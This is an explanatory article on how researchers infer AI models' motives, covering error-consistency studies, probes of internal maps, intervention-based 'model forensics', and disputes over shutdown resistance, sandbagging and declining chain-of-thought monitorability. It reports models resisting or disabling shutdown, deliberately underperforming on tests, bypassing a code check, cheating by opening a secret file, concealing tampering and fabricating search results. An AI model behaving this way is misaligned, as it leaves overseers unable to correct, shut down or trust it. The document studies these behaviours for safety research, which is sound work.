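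In the logging example, an overseer who assumes that the agent's mistakes are random will conclude that it wants to save effort. If she assumes that it wants what its instructions say, she will conclude from the same omissions that it is prone to giving up. She needs some other reason to choose between these assumptions. For example, the developers might tell her that they rewarded the agent for finishing quickly during training and never checked the logs, which would make it more plausible that the agent wants to save effort.

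The choice between the two goals doesn't matter for prediction alone. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem to having two scientific theories that always make the same predictions, so either one works for forecasting. The choice starts to matter when someone changes the agent. If the developers made it better at getting what it wants, an agent that wanted complete logs would omit fewer entries, while one that wanted to save effort might omit more.

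### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Someone with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, whereas someone who is muddled should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

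*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how much its answers differ from run to run. The researchers call variance's share of the error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

For the coding tasks, they scored each software test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and averaged the squared distance from a perfect score. If a model passes a test in a share *p* of its runs, then

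1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

A model that never passes has an error of 1, all of it bias. A model that passes in nine runs out of ten has an error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They usually ran each question at least 30 times.

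Across these tasks, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might have explained the result. The researchers therefore compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent.

Larger models did not reliably make more consistent errors. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to find the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach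 it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found that averaging the answers from several runs reduces variance, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

The finding about longer reasoning has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can lead to almost any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out. Anthropic says the original research dates from summer 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

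#### Consistent errors without a goal

The coin-collecting agent made consistent errors because it was pursuing a different goal. But an agent that was pursuing the coin and couldn't detect it would have missed it just as consistently. Similarly, a model that has learned an outdated tax rate will repeat the same error in every tax return. If a model picks the same wrong answer to one of the study's multiple-choice questions in all 30 runs, it has most likely learned something false about chemistry or history and isn't aiming to answer incorrectly.

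*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the blogger RobertM, makes a similar point. RobertM distinguishes bias that comes from a lack of ability from bias that comes from a lack of inclination. He adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers, accepted this example. Another member of the team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

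#### A goal without consistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a deceptive model's errors would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome that its developers didn't want. This argument holds only if the model acts on its goal nearly every time it has the chance.

The logging agent shows what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the overseer repeats each entry many times and scores an omission as an error. The two hypotheses then give these averages:

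| Hypothesis | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 90% |
| Saves effort | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.084 | 84% |

By this measure, the effort-saving agent is almost as incoherent as the confused one. It omits even laborious entries only 18% of the time, so most of its error counts as variance. Yet sorting the entries by effort gave odds of 57 to 1. A model that sabotaged one task in ten at random, to avoid notice, would also look incoherent. Comparing errors across different situations is therefore a better way to detect a goal than counting how often they repeat in one situation.

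High variance can have several causes too. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines three kinds of failure that need different fixes.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception to their conclusion for models that training has aimed at the wrong target. They don't think this happened in their experiments, because the tasks had clear right answers. Where it does happen, they expect the resulting bias to make up most of the error as models improve. An agent that learned to skip its logs because training rewarded only speed would be an example.

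### Evidence from inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what can be learned from behavior, so evidence from inside a system might add information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for such evidence in GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 78.7% of the time on the largest (15 by 15).

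An overseer who expected perfect moves would therefore be wrong about a fifth of the time on the largest grids. In those cases, the model might have been trying to go somewhere else, or it might have lost track of where things were.

The researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity, to decode what the model represented in each square. The probe was right about 70% of the time or somewhat more. It often got walls wrong, but on average it placed the goal less than two steps from its true position. The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map instead of the real one.

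On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. These look like sensible moves by an agent with a slightly wrong picture of its surroundings. An overseer who failed to predict them was right about the model's objective but wrong about its picture of the grid, so these failed predictions are cases of model mismatch.

This evidence is limited because a decoded map will sometimes match a wrong move by luck. There are only four possible moves, and one or two of them are usually best on any map. At every grid size, the real grid also predicted the model's moves at least slightly better than the decoded map did. The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also gives each move more chances to count as right.

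A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. To check whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had decoded the map had no effect. The map may therefore reflect information that the model has but doesn't use to choose its moves.

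The model's errors hinted that it was also drawn to keys. In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were among the best possible. But it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key, though some would have done so by chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. As with the logging agent, it is unclear whether to call this a weak goal or a habit, and the researchers didn't look inside the model to find out.

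Internal evidence can narrow the possible explanations for an error by showing what information the system had at the time. If a probe found the coin's position encoded in the coin-collecting agent's internal state as the agent ran past, it would be less likely that the agent had failed to see the coin. The probe in the grid study, however, learned to find the square that the researchers had labeled as the goal, so it could show where the model represented that square but not whether the model's goal was to reach it.

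Reading the goal itself from a system's internals is harder, even in a simple agent. Langosco and colleagues' agent had a component called the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the agent's training, so it would be an obvious place to look for a goal. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and barely changed when the coin was visible. An overseer who took the place with the highest estimates to be the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the permeable wall, and she would have been wrong all 114 times.

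## Testing explanations of motive by changing the situation

The researchers let the coin-collecting agent run through the wall to find out whether it had been heading for the wall or simply going right. Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and colleagues want investigators to run the same kind of test when a language model does something alarming. They think predictions reveal a motive when investigators use each candidate motive to predict the effect of an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the model's instructions or surroundings.

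*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation *model forensics*. The investigation can find that a bad action was a *mistake*, meaning the system caused harm without realizing it, or *misalignment*, meaning the system knowingly violated the user's intent.

Suppose a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds every deletion until a person approves it should prevent a repeat. If it wanted to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developers will need stronger and more expensive precautions.

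A system can pursue the wrong objective without being misaligned in this sense. For example, the coding model that aims only to pass tests may not know that its users want more. Investigators therefore have to find out what drove the action and whether the model knew its user would object.

### Reading the reasoning first

In *Model Incrimination*, investigators first read the model's chain of thought for hypotheses about why it acted, then test those hypotheses with interventions. The chain of thought only has to suggest hypotheses worth testing, so it doesn't have to be a true account of the model's motives.

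In one test, DeepSeek's R1 model received an easy math exam and a note from an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the copy had made the questions too easy on purpose, so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterward whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

In its reasoning, R1 argued that it was the same model that had written the note and should therefore act consistently with it. The more obvious explanation is that R1 objected to the weapons. The two explanations predict different results if someone else makes the exam too easy for the same reason. When the note came from an employee, R1 concealed the tampering in only 7.4% of runs, while other models' rates fell by half at most.

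R1 might also have trusted a note from itself more than one from a stranger. If so, it should have doubted the employee's note much more often in its reasoning, but the rates were similar, at 16.6% for the employee's note and 12.2% for the earlier copy's. Consistency was therefore the better explanation, though the concealment also depended partly on the note's wording. R1 concealed the tampering much less often when the researchers removed the sentence "I hope you understand why I did this."

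Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal an explanation that nobody would have listed beforehand. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing false and damaging claims about Anthropic, and it made up other results instead of reporting the ones it received. It had mistaken the planted text for a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, which it had been trained to ignore. From its answer alone, the model appeared to be lying to protect its developer.

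### An agent that avoided a required fix

The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to set up an automatic check on a code library, add a file and save the change to the project. The library already contained many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the change. The model was supposed to fix all the errors first, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead.

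The model's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work," which suggests laziness. It sometimes included arguments that the model's own approach was more proper than the user's, so the model may have believed it was right to leave the errors alone. The researchers worked out what each explanation predicted.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
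| Laziness: it wants to avoid the work | It goes around the check less often as the number of errors falls | It did |
| Confusion: it thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation as an outsider, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Misalignment: it knows the user would object | After going around the check, it tries to hide what it did | No sign of this |

The first result is good evidence for laziness because the prediction could easily have failed. A model that had misread its instructions should have behaved the same with ten errors as with a thousand. But the number of errors could also affect how a model interprets the request. It might reasonably doubt that someone who asked for one new file wanted changes all over the library, and it would have less reason to doubt this if only a few errors needed fixing.

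The second result counts against that explanation, but a model may judge a situation differently when it is involved. In another of the group's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number and often cheated by opening the file that contained it. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked during its own run, but never when it read a record of the run as an outsider. So its advice as an outsider may not show what it thought was right while it was working on the library.

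#### Why the missing concealment settled little

To test for misalignment, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. If Kimi knew it had done something wrong, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing all the errors, but it didn't.

This could mean that the model saw nothing wrong with what it had done, recognized that it was being tested, misunderstood the choice, or knowingly cut a corner but was unwilling to cover it up.

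The value of the result depends on how reliably the test catches models that knew the user would object, and nobody knows that rate. Suppose the test has no false positives and an investigator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Kimi knew. If the test would catch only 30% of models that knew, finding no concealment lowers her estimate to about 15%. If it would catch 95% of them, the same finding lowers her estimate to about 1%.

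The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong. They advise investigators to give a failed prediction little weight unless they have good reason to think the test would have worked. Investigators could check this by giving the same choice to a model instructed to hide its shortcuts. If that model also chose the broad review, the test would be useless.

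### A model that warned investors

Some actions have several motives. The researchers asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, only to make a company's fundraising email to investors more compelling. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this to the email.

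The researchers then changed one part of the situation at a time.

| Change | Runs in which the model warned investors |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| Ethical content removed: the product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The instructions no longer mention an automated process with few human checks | 51% |
| The review says investors face no financial risk | 54% |
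| The review says that everything the company does is legal | 56% |
| The model learns that a warning would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Several of the motives removed together | About 3% |

When the researchers removed the ethical content, the model's rate of warning investors fell by 30 percentage points, about three times as much as when they removed any other single motive. Ethical concern was therefore the largest motive they found, but the model still warned investors in about a third of runs without the ethical content.

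The model's stated reasons would have given an overseer a different impression. When it had to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in every run that included a warning, legal compliance in 97% of those runs, and ethics in 84%. But telling it that investors were safe lowered the rate by only 11 points.

The recipient also mattered. The model included a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. If its main motive had been to expose the abuse, it should have warned the reporter and the regulator at least as often as the board. The researchers infer that it was protecting people who were about to make a financial decision. But the figures also fit a simpler rule, that the model tells recipients whatever bears on their business with the company. When the researchers asked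 the model to choose between protecting the recipient and holding the company accountable as the explanation, it chose protecting the recipient all 70 times. Those answers don't rule out the simpler rule, because it wasn't one of the options.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A shutdown test designed by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, has caused more argument. The model solves math problems, requesting one at a time, and partway through it is told that its next request will shut it down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

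In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated this behavior in the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing the test. Two possible explanations were that the model was acting to preserve itself and that the instructions left unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, so even a quick look around first counted as a failure.

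| Version of the test | If it wants to survive | If its instructions are unclear | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Resists | Often resists | 7% |
| The user tells it in advance to allow a shutdown | Resists | Resists less | 84% |
| The user adds that this comes before everything else, and explains how to comply | Still resists | Complies | 100% |
| It also learns that a newer model will replace it | Resists most | Complies | 100% |
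| The shutdown comes after it has finished the problems | Resists | Complies | 100% |

Each row is based on 1,000 runs. If the model wanted to survive, that wish should have been strongest when it learned that it would be wiped and replaced, but it complied every time. By the earlier calculation for perfect scores, this puts the upper limit on its rate of resistance at about 0.3%. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs, which gives a limit of about 0.6%.

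The model's reasoning supported the same explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the problems or at least save its progress. Its reasoning also often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

#### The larger study

Palisade's own study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

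*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares the results for three of the most capable models. o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when it was also told to comply even if it couldn't finish the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers said that the instruction took priority over all others.

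Unclear instructions don't explain the 67% figure well, because an instruction to allow a shutdown even if work remains unfinished leaves little to misunderstand. Grok 4 seems more likely to have given finishing the task more weight than the instruction until the wording became extreme. But Google DeepMind's instructions also explained how to comply, because Gemini sometimes stopped responding altogether, taking this to be what the user wanted. When the team tried Palisade's instructions in its version of the test, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's. The team didn't test Grok 4, so nobody knows whether the clearer instructions would have eliminated the remaining resistance.

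#### What the two sides agree on

A member of the Palisade team has said that the team never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that he and Nanda agree the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper also attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks. Both teams found that small changes in wording have large effects. Google DeepMind adds that the models may still have a mild preference for survival, but that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

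They still disagree about what it means when a new instruction makes the behavior disappear. The Palisade researcher argues that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, so finding one reveals little. By the same reasoning, a behavior is more worrying if it took little searching to find, and his team found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

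A commenter on Google DeepMind's write-up raised a different objection, arguing that a model that can reason well will tend to resist shutdown whatever its goal is, because staying switched on helps with almost any task. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. A model that resists shutdown to finish some math problems is already reasoning this way, and a clear instruction may have outweighed that reasoning without removing it.

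One of the DeepMind researchers replied that protecting yourself because the current task requires it is different from having learned to protect yourself in general. He thinks the results fit the first and are not evidence of the second. The commenter saw no important difference, because the model only has to notice that the same argument applies to other tasks.

When the problems were finished (the last row of the table), the model had no task to protect, and it allowed the shutdown every time. This supports the DeepMind view of how the model behaves now, but it doesn't address the commenter's worry about future agents, which may have long projects that are never quite finished.

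Thorstad thinks the evidence gives little support to fears that AI systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. It comes from a single study in which the models did only a harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models. He does conclude that people should make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them.

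### The dispute over o3's low scores

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. In one experiment, a model about to take a math test finds a document saying that if it gets more than half of the arithmetic questions right, its developers won't release it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Both R1 and o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

Singh and colleagues read R1's reasoning and found that the model often took the document as a hint that the user wanted a low score. They tried to remove this confusion in two ways, without telling the model to do its best. First, they deleted an opening line about seeing whether the model could be deployed, made the document longer and marked the passage about consequences as meant only for developers. Second, they moved the passage to a list of past edits, with a note saying that models shouldn't have seen it. Both versions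 kept the threat, but R1's sandbagging largely disappeared. The same changes worked on o3, and the researchers at first concluded that confusion fully explained both models' behavior.

A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, disagreed that o3 had merely taken the document as a hint. That study had varied the consequence of a high score. o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when it led to something unrelated. A model that merely took the document as a hint should have followed it whatever the consequence.

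Singh's group replied that the test itself could have produced this pattern. The test's opening line said the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. Only a threat to deployment conflicted with that line, so only that threat would confuse the model. To separate the two explanations, they proposed removing the opening line and varying the consequences again. If confusion was the cause, o3 should stop sandbagging, but if o3 was avoiding the consequences, it should still sandbag when they affected its deployment or abilities.

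The critic already had this data from 200 runs of each version. Without the opening line, o3 still scored significantly lower under many of the threats to its deployment or abilities, and the unrelated consequences had no significant effect. Singh's group accepted that this answered their objection. They had already withdrawn the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behavior, but kept their conclusion about R1.

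The critic claimed only that avoiding the consequences explained some of o3's sandbagging. The two sides still disagree about the two changes that made the sandbagging disappear. Singh's group points out that they designed these changes for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they hadn't searched for a prompt that worked. The critic thinks a prompt that stops the sandbagging nearly always exists, even when a model is sandbagging deliberately.

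He also warns that reasoning models often reason their way to the conclusion that the user wanted whatever they were about to do. An investigator who accepts confusion as the explanation whenever the reasoning sounds confused would therefore wrongly excuse many models. Singh's group had less evidence for o3 than for R1 because they couldn't read o3's full reasoning.

Almost every investigation so far has found a more innocent explanation than the first impression suggested. Perhaps current models are mostly innocent, but these results don't show that the method can identify a guilty one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests practicing on pairs of cases in which the model does the same thing for different reasons. In one rough attempt, the records of both cases show a model sending money to an address one letter away from a friend's. In one case the model had been told to do this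 secretly, while in the other it thought it was paying the friend and the researchers changed the address in the record afterward. A good forensic method should incriminate only the model that had the secret instructions.

### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can change more than the investigator intended. In the secret-number test, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs when the researchers presented the task as a serious assessment and in 56.5% when they presented it as a casual game. But its reasoning showed that the game also encouraged it to look for a hidden trick, which led to more cheating. This partly offset the effect of reducing the pressure of being assessed, so that pressure may account for more than the 20-point difference.

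A change may also be too weak. When the researchers added a sentence telling R1 that the math test was meant to measure its maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, compared with 6.3% after their more thorough changes. R1 often mentioned the new sentence in its reasoning and then followed the document anyway. An investigator who had tried only this sentence might have wrongly ruled out confusion as the explanation.

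Strong motives can hide weaker ones. When a model has several reasons to do something, removing one may barely change its behavior. Changing the company's location in the investor email from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons to warn investors, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%.

For these reasons, *Model Incrimination* looks for agreement among independent experiments rather than relying on any single intervention. The experiments need to have different weaknesses, because ten changes of wording that all confuse the model in the same way are no stronger evidence than one.

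#### Incidents that nobody can repeat

All of these experiments were simulations that the researchers could run hundreds of times. To rerun a real incident, they would need a complete record of the agent's messages and a copy of the files it was working on. Even then, the rerun might differ if the agent had used live websites or other outside services. Another AI model could imitate those services, but the agent might notice the imitation and suspect a test.

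Being unable to rerun an incident matters most when two motives fit the record equally well. Suppose AI agents break into another company's systems during an evaluation. They may have wanted to steal the answers or to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Developers could test which of these motives is at work by giving similar agents a full description of the scoring. Agents that wanted to understand the scoring would then have much less reason to attack anyone, while agents that wanted the answers would have almost as much reason as before.

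### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Model forensics depends on reasoning text that people can read, and that text may become less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports "a substantial decrease" from earlier models in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning.

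OpenAI says models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its reasoning in normal use. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions.

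Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until people can't read any of a model's reasoning.

Forensics would suffer sooner than monitoring. A monitor answers questions someone has already thought of, such as whether the model is trying to hide something. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that an investigator needs to read the reasoning to learn which questions to ask, so even a monitor that answered every yes-or-no question perfectly wouldn't be enough. For example, nobody investigating Claude Opus 4.5's made-up search results would have asked about prompt injections without some reason to suspect one.

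Anthropic had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with tools that read the model's internal activity did no better than agents that just read the transcript. Training on the results of these experiments was more promising, because models trained to predict how edits would change their own behavior could also do so in settings that the training had not included. If a model's reasoning became unreadable, investigators could still use its predictions to choose which changes to try, then check the predictions by making those changes.
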